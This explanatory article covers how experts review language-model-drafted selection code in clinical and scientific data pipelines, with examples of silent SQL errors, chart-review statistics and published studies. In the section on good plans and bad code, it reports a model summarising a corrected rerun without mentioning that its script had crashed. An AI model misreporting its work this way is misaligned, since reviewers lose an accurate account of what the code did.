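# The reliability of expert review of AI-drafted code in safety-critical data pipelines

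## What is expert review of AI-drafted code in a data pipeline?

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that turns raw records into a dataset, a result or an alert. Hospitals, drug companies and research groups hold more records than anyone can read, so they use pipelines to find the ones that matter, such as patients who qualify for a trial, detector readings worth keeping, or people who should get a letter. A programmer or a statistician used to write all of these programs. Now a language model, a system trained on text that can produce code from a request in ordinary English, often writes the first draft. Expert review is the check of that draft by a person with the relevant expertise before anyone uses the output.

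Expert review of AI-drafted code is now part of daily work. *ASCENT* (Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the drug company Bayer in which a model turns epidemiological questions into database queries under expert supervision. Between 12 July and 21 September 2026, 36 users made 13,002 calls to it. *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion* covers a related use, translating a trial's eligibility rules into queries that find matching patients.

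### One task from question to decision

In an invented example, a hospital learns that drug X builds up to dangerous levels in people whose kidneys clear it slowly. The hospital wants its pharmacist to get an alert for each adult patient who takes drug X and has reduced kidney function.

A clinician turns the question into a specification, the statement of what the code should do. Laboratories report kidney function as an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which estimates how much blood the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. Lower is worse. The specification reads: select every patient aged 18 or over who has an active prescription for drug X and whose most recent eGFR is below 60. A model drafts this in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

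```sql
SELECT patient_id FROM current_patients
WHERE age >= 18 AND on_drug_x = TRUE
  AND latest_egfr < 60;
```

Everything after WHERE is the selection condition, the logical test that decides whether the program keeps, drops or flags a record. The patients who pass the test form the cohort, the set of people or records that an analysis selects. A phenotyping algorithm is a set of rules that finds patients with a given condition in health records, usually by combining diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. An expert reads the draft and approves or corrects it. The hospital then runs the query every night, and the pharmacist decides for each patient on the list whether to lower the dose, ring the ward or do nothing.

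Suppose the model had written `age > 18`. The query would still run and the list would look normal, but every 18-year-old on drug X would be missing. This is a silent error, in which the code runs to the end and gives a plausible but wrong result. The condition is over-restrictive because it leaves out records that it should select. The condition `latest_egfr < 90` would be over-broad and let in records that don't belong, though the pharmacist would at least see the extra names. Models make both kinds of error. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a strict inequality left the cohort 184 short of the reference 5,978 in six separate runs, and one query in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* omitted the requirement that patients be adults.

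### Three things a reviewer can check

The easiest check is whether the code runs, because running it gives the answer. A misspelt column name, for example, stops the query with an error message. This check also needs an expert the least. The Bayer system repairs queries automatically after such failures, so most queries that reach a human reader there have presumably run already.

To check that the code matches the specification, the reviewer reads it and compares each condition with the phrase it should express, such as `>= 18` with "18 or over" and `< 60` with "below 60". Fritsche Lab's *Critical Eye*, a guide for researchers who use models to write analysis code, recommends going through the draft line by line before running it, as if a junior colleague had written it. Reading the code may not be enough. In the kidney query, someone has to find out whether the column `latest_egfr` holds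 the most recent result or, say, the one from admission.

The specification must also match the clinical or scientific intention. The kidney query has problems here, even though it runs and follows its specification exactly. A patient whose last blood test was normal but two years old will not trigger an alert, even if her kidneys have deteriorated since. In a sudden kidney injury, eGFR lags behind the damage because the blood marker used to calculate it takes time to build up. The limit of 60 may also be wrong for drug X. If the dose only needs to change below 30, the pharmacist will get many alerts about people in no danger and may start to ignore them. Comparing the SQL with the specification will not reveal any of these problems. One of the test questions that Ziletti and colleagues wrote for their system, about the cervical cancer screening rate among adult women, has the same problem.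 A literal query counts women who no longer have a cervix and so are not eligible for routine screening.

In engineering, verification means checking whether code conforms to its specified requirements, and validation means checking whether it satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. The IEEE standard (2024) covers both.

Published evaluations don't always distinguish between these, which affects how to interpret their results. Wu and colleagues had a model re-analyse a published eye-disease dataset. They checked whether each script finished, then compared its numbers with the published ones. Where the numbers differed, a researcher with six years' experience of clinical data analysis reviewed the code. The errors arose naturally in the model's code. This is a sensible way to study a model, but it depends on having the right answer beforehand, which a reviewer in ordinary work doesn't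 have. The published code also didn't account for the correlation between records from the same patient, and the model's scripts repeated the omission, so a script could match the published numbers and still be wrong.

### Who reviews, and what each can know

The reviewer is often a domain specialist, such as a clinician, epidemiologist or physicist, who may or may not be a skilled programmer. In the kidney example, she would probably know that eGFR lags in acute injury and have a view on the limit of 60, but she might not notice a missing equals sign or know how SQL treats a patient with no eGFR on file.

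A programmer is more likely to see those things and to ask where `latest_egfr` comes from, but has no grounds for preferring 60 to 30. A statistician is strongest on how the cohort was put together, including who belongs in the denominator, which time window applies, and whether the patients without a test differ from the rest. These are only reasonable expectations based on training, and how often each kind of reviewer catches an error has to be measured.

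They may all lack some of the necessary knowledge. Suppose one ward uses a bedside analyser that files its eGFR results under a different test name. The query will miss that ward's patients, and a reviewer can't tell this from the code. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, such wrong exclusions are often hard to spot during data preparation because the researcher lacks access to and knowledge of the record system's configuration, the hospital's workflow and each department's recording habits. A laboratory manager might be able to spot the problem, but nobody may have thought to ask them.

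Expert review of AI-drafted code may also not be independent. The AQuA Book's *Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, a draft chapter of the British government's guidance on quality assurance for analysis, separates the analyst, who carries out the work and checks it, from the assurer, who reviews those checks and must be independent of the analyst. In these terms, the clinician who asks a model for code and then reviews it is still the analyst checking her own work, even though it feels like a second pair of eyes because she didn't write the code. If she forgot about out-of-date blood tests when she wrote the specification, she will probably forget about them again when she reads the SQL.

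At Bayer, the work was roughly divided between the system, which inspected tables, looked up medical codes and wrote queries, and experts, who judged whether the analysis was clinically and methodologically defensible. Ziletti and colleagues report that the consequential mistakes were in queries that ran without error and returned plausible numbers, for instance by counting individual billing records when the question was about hospital stays. The output often contained warning signs, such as an implausible zero, a near-perfect match or a count at odds with clinical expectation. This evidence is the developers' own summary of session logs and users' reports, and the errors arose in actual use. The summary doesn't include a count of the errors that experts missed, so we can't tell from it how reliable their judgement was.

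### What makes a pipeline safety-critical

A pipeline is safety-critical when an error in its output can lead to serious harm and no later step can be relied on to stop it. This depends more on how the output is used than on the code. If the hospital ran the kidney query only to estimate how many patients a future study might recruit, omitting an 18-year-old patient would hardly matter. When the same three lines drive the alert, she may get an overdose, because the pharmacist can dismiss a false alert but has no way to restore a missing one.

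Flawed evidence can also cause harm. If a drug-safety study leaves out the patients the drug injured, the drug looks safe and goes on to harm people who were never in the dataset. Standards call for more checking when more is at stake. IEEE sets its requirements by "integrity level", and The AQuA Book's *Definitions and concepts* says analysis should be "appropriately assured" and proportionate to its effect.

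### An age limit in England's breast screening programme

People, not AI models, wrote the systems behind England's breast screening programme, and the problem there concerned a single eligibility limit. On 2 May 2018 the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that women had missed their final screening invitation, and a computer algorithm was blamed. Healthcare IT News' *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds* gives his figures as around 450,000 women, of whom between 135 and 270 might have had their lives shortened. The algorithm belonged to AgeX, a trial that randomly offered extra screening to women just below and just above the usual ages.

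The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) came to a different conclusion. The software had broadly worked as its designers intended. Since the late 1980s the programme had chosen women by year of birth, so that the last invitation came in the calendar year in which a woman turned 68, 69 or 70. Then in November 2013 a new national specification required screening every 36 months "until they reach the age of 71". Reduced to invented SQL, the two rules look almost the same:

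```sql
WHERE screening_year - birth_year BETWEEN 50 AND 70  -- long-standing practice
WHERE age_on_screening_day BETWEEN 50 AND 70         -- the 2013 wording
```

A woman born in November 1945 is invited by her local unit in spring 2013, when she is 67. The unit sends its next round of invitations in spring 2016. The first rule subtracts 1945 from 2016, gets 71 and excludes her, although she is 70 until November. The University of Oxford, whose researchers lead the AgeX trial, says this gap affects about one in six women reaching 70. It adds that the older rule did not reduce the number of invitations a woman received, but that they started and ended half a year earlier on average.

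About 196,000 women received letters, but Public Health England, the agency that supported the programme, later found that it had wrongly included some 74,000 of them. Of the remaining 122,000, the Independent Breast Screening Review concluded that about 5,000 had truly missed an invitation, probably because of staff errors in using two awkward computer systems and delays in the screening rounds. The other 117,000 had missed one only under the 2013 wording, which did not apply to around 55,000 of them because they had passed their last invitation too early. Together with the 74,000 wrongly included, this means about 129,000 letters were sent by mistake.

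Nobody had compared the software with the new specification. A comparison should have exposed the mismatch, but it would not have shown which was wrong. The independent reviewers thought the specification was the mistake and that, if the specification had not changed policy, "there was no incident". Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) also identified the mismatch as the principal cause, but still described a system failure to offer over 120,000 women their final screen. The Department of Health and Social Care kept the upper limit at 70 years and 364 days for the time being and had the software changed to match, according to its *Government response to the Independent Breast Screening Review recommendations* (2019). If a model had drafted new invitation code from the 2013 text, it would presumably have used exact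 age. A reviewer who compared the code only with the specification would have passed it, and the national programme would have changed without a decision by anyone.

The Independent Breast Screening Review also describes a smaller fault, this one in a selection condition. The AgeX code used a date that staff entered for each batch of invitations to work out who was above the ordinary age range. If a unit entered the January date for a batch with screening in December 2015 and January 2016, the code treated everyone born before 1946 as too old for the ordinary programme. The trial could then randomly leave uninvited a woman born on 15 December 1945, who was still 69 when her screening fell due. Temenos, which maintained the software, had queried the use of this date in 2009. The government's product owner told the company by email to carry on, although units were known to enter the date in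 different ways. Officials discovered the problem in 2017, when new national data showed them the ages of the women the trial had excluded.

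## How can a selection condition be wrong, and what trace does the error leave?

The AgeX date fault put some women on the wrong side of an age limit. Any faulty selection condition misplaces records in this way. The intended set, I, contains the records that the condition should select, and the selected set, S, contains the records that it does select. If the two sets are the same, the condition is right, however odd the code looks. If they differ, the query wrongly leaves out any records in I but not in S, and wrongly includes any in S but not in I.

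A condition that is both over-restrictive and over-broad has a mixed error. The year-of-birth rule for breast screening had a mixed error when judged against exact age, because it left out some women of 70 and let in women of 49 who would turn 50 later in the year. The same rule had no error when judged against long-standing practice, so a reviewer has to decide what I is before she can say what is wrong with S. A written definition may not be enough to decide this. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that different people will turn the same official definition of a hospital complication into different code.

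Two standard measures correspond to the two kinds of misplaced record:

sensitivity = |I ∩ S| / |I|

positive predictive value = |I ∩ S| / |S|

I ∩ S is the set of records in both I and S, and bars around a set give the number of records in it. Sensitivity is the share of eligible records that the query finds, so every wrong omission lowers it. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected records that are eligible, so every wrong inclusion lowers it. A condition that is only over-restrictive therefore has a PPV of 100%, even if it misses most eligible records. Cohort size can also mislead, because a mixed error that leaves out 100 eligible patients and includes 100 ineligible ones still gives the correct total.

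### Common faults and their direction

A slightly longer version of the kidney query can have more faults. Suppose drug Y carries the same danger as drug X, the hospital trusts only eGFR results from the past year, and it leaves out dialysis patients because the kidney unit already sets their doses.

```sql
WHERE age >= 18
  AND (on_drug_x = TRUE OR on_drug_y = TRUE)
  AND latest_egfr < 60
  AND egfr_date >= CURRENT_DATE - 365
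  AND NOT (on_dialysis = TRUE)
```

Software testers classified faults in logical conditions long before language models wrote code. *Fault Classes and Error Detection in Specification Based Testing* (Kuhn, 1998) lists about ten classes, and *Evaluating and comparing fault-based testing strategies for general Boolean specifications* (Sun, Zai and Liu, 2015) uses seven that partly overlap with Kuhn's. Most of the class names can be applied to the kidney query.

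| Change to the query | Name in software testing | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|
| `age > 18` for `age >= 18` | wrong relational operator | over-restrictive |
| `latest_egfr <= 60` for `< 60` | wrong relational operator | over-broad |
| AND for OR between the two drugs | operator reference fault | over-restrictive |
| no brackets around the two drugs | associative shift fault | over-broad |
| eGFR test dropped | literal omission, or missing condition | over-broad |
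| `AND ward = 'renal'` added | literal insertion | over-restrictive |
| drug Y dropped | term omission | over-restrictive |
| `admission_egfr` for `latest_egfr` | variable or literal reference fault | usually mixed |

Wu and colleagues' model lost 184 eyes to the same kind of fault as the strict inequality in the first row. The brackets are also easy to overlook. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so without them the condition means "adults on drug X, plus anyone on drug Y who passes the remaining tests". The list then includes every adult on drug X, whatever their kidney function, and children on drug Y with a low eGFR.

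As with the two drugs, a code missing from a list makes the condition over-restrictive, because `drug_code IN (40, 7099)` means "code 40 or code 7099" and omitting a code removes one of the alternatives. A time window wrongly excludes records if it is too short, wrongly includes them if it is too long, and does both if it is in the wrong place. If the query asked for results from the last calendar year instead of the last 365 days, it would drop this year's blood tests and accept some that are well over a year old.

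### Exclusions reverse the direction

All of this applies when the faulty test is used to include patients. When it is used to exclude them, the effect on the list is reversed. If the dialysis test is too broad and also matches patients who had a single session years ago, the query removes too many people and the list is over-restrictive. If it is too narrow, some dialysis patients stay on the list, making it over-broad.

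*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in hospital software that ignored or mishandled how patients take a drug. One tool recruited older adults on several blood pressure drugs for a trial. Its drug list included minoxidil, which is sold both as a blood pressure tablet and as a hair loss treatment, so the tool also picked up people who were treating baldness. At another organisation, an alert was meant to appear for smokers who were not taking a drug to help them stop. Its list of such drugs included varenicline, and when a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came onto the market, the spray was added automatically and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. Both lists were too broad, but the error added patients in the trial tool, which used its list to include people, and missed patients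 in the alert, which used its list to exclude them.

Missing codes can also make a selection too narrow or too broad. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, describe an alert that reminds doctors to order a blood test for patients on a certain drug. If the pharmacy changes the drug's code and nobody updates the rule, the alert stops. If the laboratory changes the blood test's code, the alert may continue for patients who have already had the test. Missing medical history can cause the same two errors. The hospital extraction guide notes that a criterion about a chronic condition may require records from three to five years before the study. A query that searches only the study period will miss some of these histories, making the cohort too small if the history was required and too large if it was a reason for exclusion.

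Empty fields are an exception to this pattern. When SQL compares an empty field with a value, the result is null, a third truth value meaning "unknown". The documentation of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, shows that NOT applied to null is still null, and so is TRUE AND null. PartiQL's *WHERE clause*, a page from the documentation of a related query language, says that, as in SQL, a row is dropped when its condition evaluates to null. The condition `NOT (on_dialysis = TRUE)` therefore drops a patient whose dialysis field is empty, just as it drops a dialysis patient, although someone following the English instruction "leave out patients on dialysis" would have kept her.

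If only the kidney unit fills in that field, nearly the whole hospital disappears from the list and someone will presumably notice, but perhaps nobody will if just one ward leaves it empty. In PostgreSQL, `on_dialysis IS NOT TRUE` would keep the patients whose field is empty. That may also be wrong, since an empty field could mean "no" or "nobody asked", and the specification has to define how to treat it.

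### Which records can expose a fault

A record can expose a fault only if the correct condition, P, and the faulty one, P′, treat it differently. Kuhn writes this as P ⊕ P′, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of the two is true. The records that meet this test are the misplaced records from the set account. For `age > 18`, they are the patients aged exactly 18 who pass every other test. A reviewer who opens only other patients' charts will not see the error, however many they open.

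Kuhn works through the condition "(p and q) or r", which has eight possible combinations of true and false values. Wrongly negating the whole bracket changes the result for four of them, negating only q changes it for two, and writing r in place of q changes it for one. The smaller groups lie inside the larger ones, so a test that exposes the last fault also exposes the other two, though the reverse is not always true. This matches earlier experiments, in which testers' methods caught nearly all the negated expressions but fewer of the swapped variables.

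Dropping q also changes only one combination. Kuhn considers missing conditions extremely common and cites an investigation in which about half of the faults in public bug reports were omissions. Those reports concerned ordinary software written by people, so the figure may not apply to selection conditions written by a language model.

Kuhn's proofs cover conditions written in a standard layout, as a series of alternatives joined by OR. People seldom write a whole specification that way, but Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) extended the approach to conditions in any form. In *An extended fault class hierarchy for specification-based testing*, Lau and Yu (2005) added more fault types and pointed out that the results apply to conditions in specifications and also to those in programs, which include WHERE clauses.

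Under the theory, two kinds of patient are also the most informative to check. Sun and colleagues use the term "near false point" for a case that fails only one test, such as a 17-year-old on drug X with a recent eGFR of 40. If she appears on the list, the age test is missing or too loose. A "unique true point" is a case that qualifies through only one of the alternatives, such as an eligible patient on drug Y but not drug X. If he is absent, the query may be missing drug Y. Sun and colleagues compared 18 ways of choosing test cases, without human reviewers, on more than 4,000 randomly generated conditions with seeded faults. The family of methods that usually did best selects both kinds of case. A few randomly chosen charts from a hospital's records may include neither.

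### Fifty charts out of 10,000

Reviewers often check a cohort by reading a few charts. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 records are eligible, and a reviewer who never misjudges a chart opens 50 at random. She can draw them from the patients the rule selected or from those it left out.

The over-broad rule in this example selects all 1,000 eligible patients and 100 ineligible ones. If the reviewer draws 50 of the selected charts at random, the chance that none belongs to the 100 ineligible patients is (1000/1100) × (999/1099) × … × (951/1051), or just under 1%. The over-restrictive rule selects 900 patients, all eligible, so she will find nothing wrong even if she reads all 900 charts. The 100 missing patients are among the 9,100 that the rule left out. If she draws 50 of those charts at random, the chance that none belongs to a missing patient is (9000/9100) × (8999/9099) × … × (8951/9051), or about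 57%.

| Rule | Selected | Eligible among them | Sensitivity | PPV | Error found in 50 selected charts | Error found in 50 unselected charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-broad | 1,100 | 1,000 | 100% | 91% | 99% | never |
| Over-restrictive | 900 | 900 | 90% | 100% | never | 42% |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% | over 99% | 43% |

The first two rules each misplace 100 patients, but the wrongly excluded patients are harder to find. They make up one in 91 of the much larger unselected group, while the wrongly selected patients make up one in 11 of the selected group. The reviewer would need to open about 410 unselected charts to have a 99% chance of finding a wrongly excluded patient. If the rule had wrongly excluded only ten people, perhaps the 18-year-olds, opening 50 unselected charts would give her about a 5% chance of finding one. The mixed rule could also mislead her, because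 she would almost certainly find some of the wrongly selected patients and might correct only that half of the error.

In practice, even a well-built rule usually selects some patients wrongly, so finding one such patient during chart review doesn't prove that the code has a fault.

*Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation* states in its introduction that researchers typically review a small subset of the patients that the algorithm identified. Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues (2025), in *When algorithms infer gender*, found 20 studies of algorithms that infer patients' gender from health records. Eleven reported only the positive predictive value, which Gronsbell and colleagues call relatively common in phenotyping because chart review takes time and money. Seven did a fuller check. One of these, by DeVone and colleagues, compared a rule based on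 diagnosis codes with self-reports from 1.5 million American veterans. The rule found only 34% of the transgender and gender-diverse veterans. Yet among the people it left out, the share classified correctly still rounded to 100% because that group was so large.

A rule with a higher PPV can be the worse choice if it misses many true cases. *Characterizing the Clinical and Genetic Spectrum of Polycystic Ovary Syndrome* compared several rules for finding women with this hormonal disorder, and clinical experts and trained reviewers read 50 charts for each. A broad rule based on diagnosis codes selected 41,205 women with a PPV of 30%, and a strict one selected 8,340 with a PPV of 98%. That is roughly 12,400 true cases for the broad rule and 8,200 for the strict one. The strict rule therefore seems to miss thousands of women who have the disorder, although 50 charts per rule are too few to be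 sure how many. A geneticist who needs few false positives may be right to accept that loss, but it could be dangerous in a safety alert.

Reading unselected charts helps only if the reviewer scales her counts up to the size of each group. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example with 100 selected patients and 1,000 unselected ones. A reviewer checks 50 charts from each group and finds 49 true cases among the selected and three missed cases among the unselected. Sensitivity in the charts she read is 49/52, or 94%. Scaled to the full groups, her counts become 98 true cases among the selected and about 60 among the unselected, so the corrected sensitivity is 98/158, or 62%.

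Even the corrected sensitivity of 62% is a rough figure. Bhasin and colleagues' interval for the unselected group implies between about 21 and 162 missed patients, which would put sensitivity between 38% and 82%. Their published interval for the corrected sensitivity, 55% to 68%, therefore looks too narrow.

### Who notices a missing record

In daily use, the people who see a pipeline's output also act as a check on it. Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults in the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016). People had written the rules, and the faults arose naturally. Two stopped alerts that should have appeared, and two produced alerts that should not have.

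One of the silent alerts reminded doctors to order a blood lead test for two-year-olds. Someone had added two clauses to its rule, on sex and smoking status, apparently by accident and without entering values to match. The software treated both as false, so the alert could never appear. It failed for 850 days, and the researchers estimate that about 177,000 alerts were missed, although one child can trigger the alert many times. They discovered the gap by graphing how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared. By then somebody had removed the clauses, also without recording it, and the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

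The other silent alert concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still appeared for them. The number of alerts fell slowly as these patients stopped taking the drug and new patients started under the new code. A researcher discovered the fault in February 2013, when he tried to show the alert to an audience and it didn't appear.

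Users reported the two excess faults almost at once. After a software upgrade, the system's recommendations included a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. The other fault affected an alert meant to suggest aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not yet taking one. The service that classified drugs broke down and reported that no drug belonged to that class, so the alert excluded nobody and appeared for every patient with the disease. Finding and repairing the cause took several weeks.

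Four faults at one hospital are limited evidence, but the nine from 2022 look similar. In three of the false-alarm cases, Wright and colleagues learned of the fault from comments clinicians typed when dismissing the alert, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" They found the varenicline fault only because one of them happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the nasal spray. The recruitment tool with the hair-loss patients is a partial exception, because it was over-broad but only a later audit of its logic revealed the fault. An over-broad error is easy to see only if someone who knows what the records should look like checks them, which may not happen for a research dataset with 40,000 rows.

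Collections of known faults can't show how many of each kind exist. Wright and colleagues classified 68 alert malfunctions from 14 American sites, found mainly through user reports. Many caused false alerts, and missing alerts were also common. Users can more easily report an alert they see than one that never appears, so the collection probably understates how common missing alerts are, even though the researchers also searched alert logs for unexplained changes.

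Those searches depend on an alert having worked before. The lead alert stood out because its graph fell to zero and then recovered, while similar alerts for children of other ages continued as usual. If a language model drafts a condition that is too restrictive from its first run, the graph will show no such drop, and the first count will be treated as normal.

Someone who suspects that records are missing may still be unable to find the gap. The hospital extraction guide gives examples for patients with a catheter in a large vein. The record system may have listed the device under a mistyped name for some period, or the kidney department may record dialysis catheters on its own form. If the engineer who extracts the data overlooks how intensive care records the device, a patient can appear to lose her catheter on entering intensive care and regain it on leaving. In each case the researcher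 receives a table that looks normal, because the missing records leave no blank rows. The guide draws on its authors' experience and selected literature, and doesn't count how often each problem occurs. It recommends that hospitals extract all admissions for the period, where ethical approval allows, and that researchers then apply the selection criteria together with engineers and clinicians, so the excluded records can still be checked.

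## Which logic errors do language models make in clinical and scientific data code?

People wrote the faulty hospital rules described so far. To list a language model's errors reliably, researchers need a task whose right answer they already know. A reference implementation, which is a trusted program for the same task, helps because they can compare the model's code with it. Wu and colleagues had one for their eye-disease dataset and reported the results run by run.

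### Twenty-seven runs on one dataset

The dataset describes 7,802 eyes with wet age-related macular degeneration, in which leaking blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London treated them with repeated injections between October 2008 and February 2020, and measured vision by the number of letters a patient could read on a standard chart. The published analysis covered how long an eye took to reach 70 letters, how long it stayed there, and how long it took to fall to 35.

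Between 27 February and 4 July 2026, Wu and colleagues gave this dataset to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used the model in three modes: Chat, where it can't run scripts on its own; Code, where it writes and runs them; and Cowork, where it may also choose the programming language and the methods. They tried three levels of instruction in each mode and ran each combination three times in separate sessions, for 27 runs in total.

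In nine runs, the model only had to propose research questions. In another nine, it received a high-level aim, consisting of the three outcome definitions, and had to write an analysis plan and then the code. In the remaining nine, it had to write code from a detailed plan that the researchers had drafted from the published methods. The researchers never gave the model the original paper or its code. The model finished 17 of the 18 runs that required code.

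Seven of the nine runs that worked from the high-level aim selected 5,794 eyes for the first outcome, 184 fewer than the reference. Wu and colleagues trace the loss in all six Chat and Code runs to a strict inequality, which made the selection too restrictive. The seventh, a Cowork run, has the same count in their results table. The model made the same error in separate sessions, so two runs of the same model can agree and both be wrong.

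### A detailed plan fixed the cohort but not the formula

With the detailed plan, seven of the eight runs that finished selected all 5,978 eyes. (The article's text reports this for all eight, but its results table lists 5,809 for one of them.) The plan also included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the formula for the hazard ratio, and an explanation of why. A hazard ratio compares how quickly different groups reach an outcome. The reference value of 1.434 means that, at any given moment, an eye was about 43% more likely to reach 70 letters for each extra five letters of starting vision. The number of injections keeps rising during treatment and depends partly on how the eye is doing, so including it can distort this estimate.

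According to the article's text, every completed run included the injections anyway. The article isn't entirely consistent on this, because a footnote to the results table describes them as a required variable that the runs handled wrongly, but the reference script does leave them out. In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio fell to between 1.219 and 1.264, up to 15% too low. In the other four, it was between 1.430 and 1.436. Someone who checked only the hazard ratio would have passed half of the scripts that broke the plan. Wu and colleagues suggest that models reproduce a pattern in a plan more reliably than they follow an instruction to leave something out.

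One of the runs with a low hazard ratio also split the follow-up data incorrectly. The analysis divides each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row per interval, so that a variable can change over time. Working in Python instead of R, the model made the intervals too short and produced 83,088 rows where the reference has 35,949. This raised concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance measures how well a statistical model ranks the eyes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect order, so the faulty analysis looked better than the correct one. The same run also reversed the direction of another result. It found that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and its summary presented this as a paradox, with no warning that the code might be wrong.

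### Why the output looked normal

| | Reference | Five of the runs with 5,794 eyes | Lowest hazard ratio | Run with too many rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes in the first cohort | 5,978 | 5,794 | 5,978 | 5,809 |
| Hazard ratio per five letters | 1.434 | about 1.44 | 1.219 | 1.261 |
| Concordance | 0.749 | 0.749 | not given | 0.867 |

A reader who didn't know the reference would find nothing worrying in the second column of results. Those five runs gave a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, which is equivalent to about 1.44 per five letters (1.075⁵) and agrees with the published analysis. The median time for eyes to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years throughout.

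The median is bound to be insensitive to an error of this size, because the 184 missing eyes are 3% of the cohort. Even if all of them improved unusually fast, or all unusually slowly, the new median would still lie between the old 48.5th and 51.5th percentiles, leaving aside patients who dropped out of follow-up. The loss hardly matters in a study of average outcomes. But if a clinic used the same condition to decide which patients to call back, it would make no appointments for those 184 eyes.

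A count of 5,794 is no more suspicious than 5,978. When Wu and colleagues asked the model about the published study in separate sessions, without the data files, it gave the correct cohort size, possibly using a web search. But in the analysis sessions it reported the 5,794 that its code had produced.

### Good plans and bad code

The two best analysis plans led to the worst code. One plan correctly called for treating vision as a continuous measure, in five-letter steps, but the script sorted vision into categories and crashed. The model's summary described a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. The other plan excluded the injection count, but the model included it in the formula and got a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan led to a cohort of exactly 5,978 and a hazard ratio of 1.427.

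Nine plans are too few to show that plan quality makes no difference, and the researchers' detailed plan did fix most of the cohorts. But even an excellent plan may not specify whether a limit includes the boundary value, and the code may not follow the plan. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may produce prose and code by separate processes, or may lose track of long instructions, but they didn't test either explanation. A reviewer who approves the plan still has to check the code, and Wu and colleagues' checklist for reviewers makes comparing the two a separate step.

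The model also repeated weaknesses in the published analysis. The formula behind the hazard ratio assumes that the ratio stays constant over time, but for several variables it didn't. The model didn't test this assumption in any of the original runs. When Wu and colleagues later told it to run diagnostic checks, it ran them in 17 of 18 runs.

The study covers one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, and the researchers could have missed faults that left the numbers unchanged.

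### Rules for finding patients with a disease

A phenotyping algorithm consists almost entirely of selection conditions, while a survival analysis needs only a few. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* tested OpenAI's o3 (released April 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (released August 2025) on writing SQL to identify patients with acute kidney injury, autoimmune disease, inherited high cholesterol, major cardiovascular events or type 2 diabetes. The definitions came from PheKB, a public library of phenotyping algorithms.

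Each model worked from the full document, from its text and tables alone, or from its diagrams alone, which gave 30 queries. It outlined the rules, checked the outline against the document, wrote the SQL and then reviewed the SQL, so the remaining errors had survived two rounds of self-checking. Two experts in clinical phenotyping scored each query from 0 to 4 on seven qualities, including logic, time limits and choice of codes. They agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 for o3 and 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.1, where 1 is perfect agreement. All the queries ran after minor fixes.

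The errors arose naturally, and the study sorts them into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fidelity | o3 accepted a single diagnosis or test result for autoimmune disease, although the definition requires repeated diagnoses over time |
| Incomplete sets of codes | Claude Opus 4.1 left out many diagnosis and laboratory codes for kidney injury |
| Database structure and implementation | Claude Opus 4.1 searched for words in the names of clinical concepts instead of using their codes |
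| Thresholds and parameters | Claude Opus 4.1 wrote "at least 3 times baseline" for "more than 3 times baseline" in grading kidney injury |
| Hallucinations | Claude Opus 4.1 invented autoimmune conditions and left out many real ones |
| Over-generalisation | o3 merged several separate routes to a diabetes diagnosis into broad OR conditions |
| Misread format | o3 omitted exclusions for inherited high cholesterol that appeared only in the diagrams |

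Claude Opus 4.1 hallucinated a requirement that serum creatinine, the blood marker used to calculate eGFR, be below 30. The kidney injury definition has no such limit, and adding it could do far more damage in some hospitals than in others because they report creatinine in different units. American laboratories usually use milligrams per decilitre, where a healthy result is about 1, so the limit would remove only implausible values. Many other countries use micromoles per litre, where a healthy result is roughly 60 to 110, so the limit would remove almost everyone.

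Queries written from diagrams alone scored far lower than the others, especially on logic, time limits and codes, partly because a flowchart often lacks the code lists that a query needs. But missing information can't explain why o3 dropped the cholesterol exclusions, since they were in the diagram. Queries written from text and tables without diagrams scored nearly as well as those written from the full document.

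Autoimmune disease scored highest, which the study attributes to documentation that sets out the rules in pseudo-code, an outline written almost like a program. This may be right, although removing the pseudo-code and diagrams in the text-only condition lowered scores only slightly on average. The study also concludes that documentation, rather than model ability, was the main bottleneck. Some errors don't fit that conclusion. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 changed the "more than 3 times" specified in the kidney definition.

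No one checked the selected patients against their medical charts, so the study can't say how many people each error would have misplaced.

### Questions to a hospital database

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL*. They wrote 633 clinical questions about MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records from a single health system, and tested 22 models on them. A typical question asks for the lowest sodium level on admission among men with heart failure. If a query failed to run, the model received the error message and had up to two chances to fix the query.

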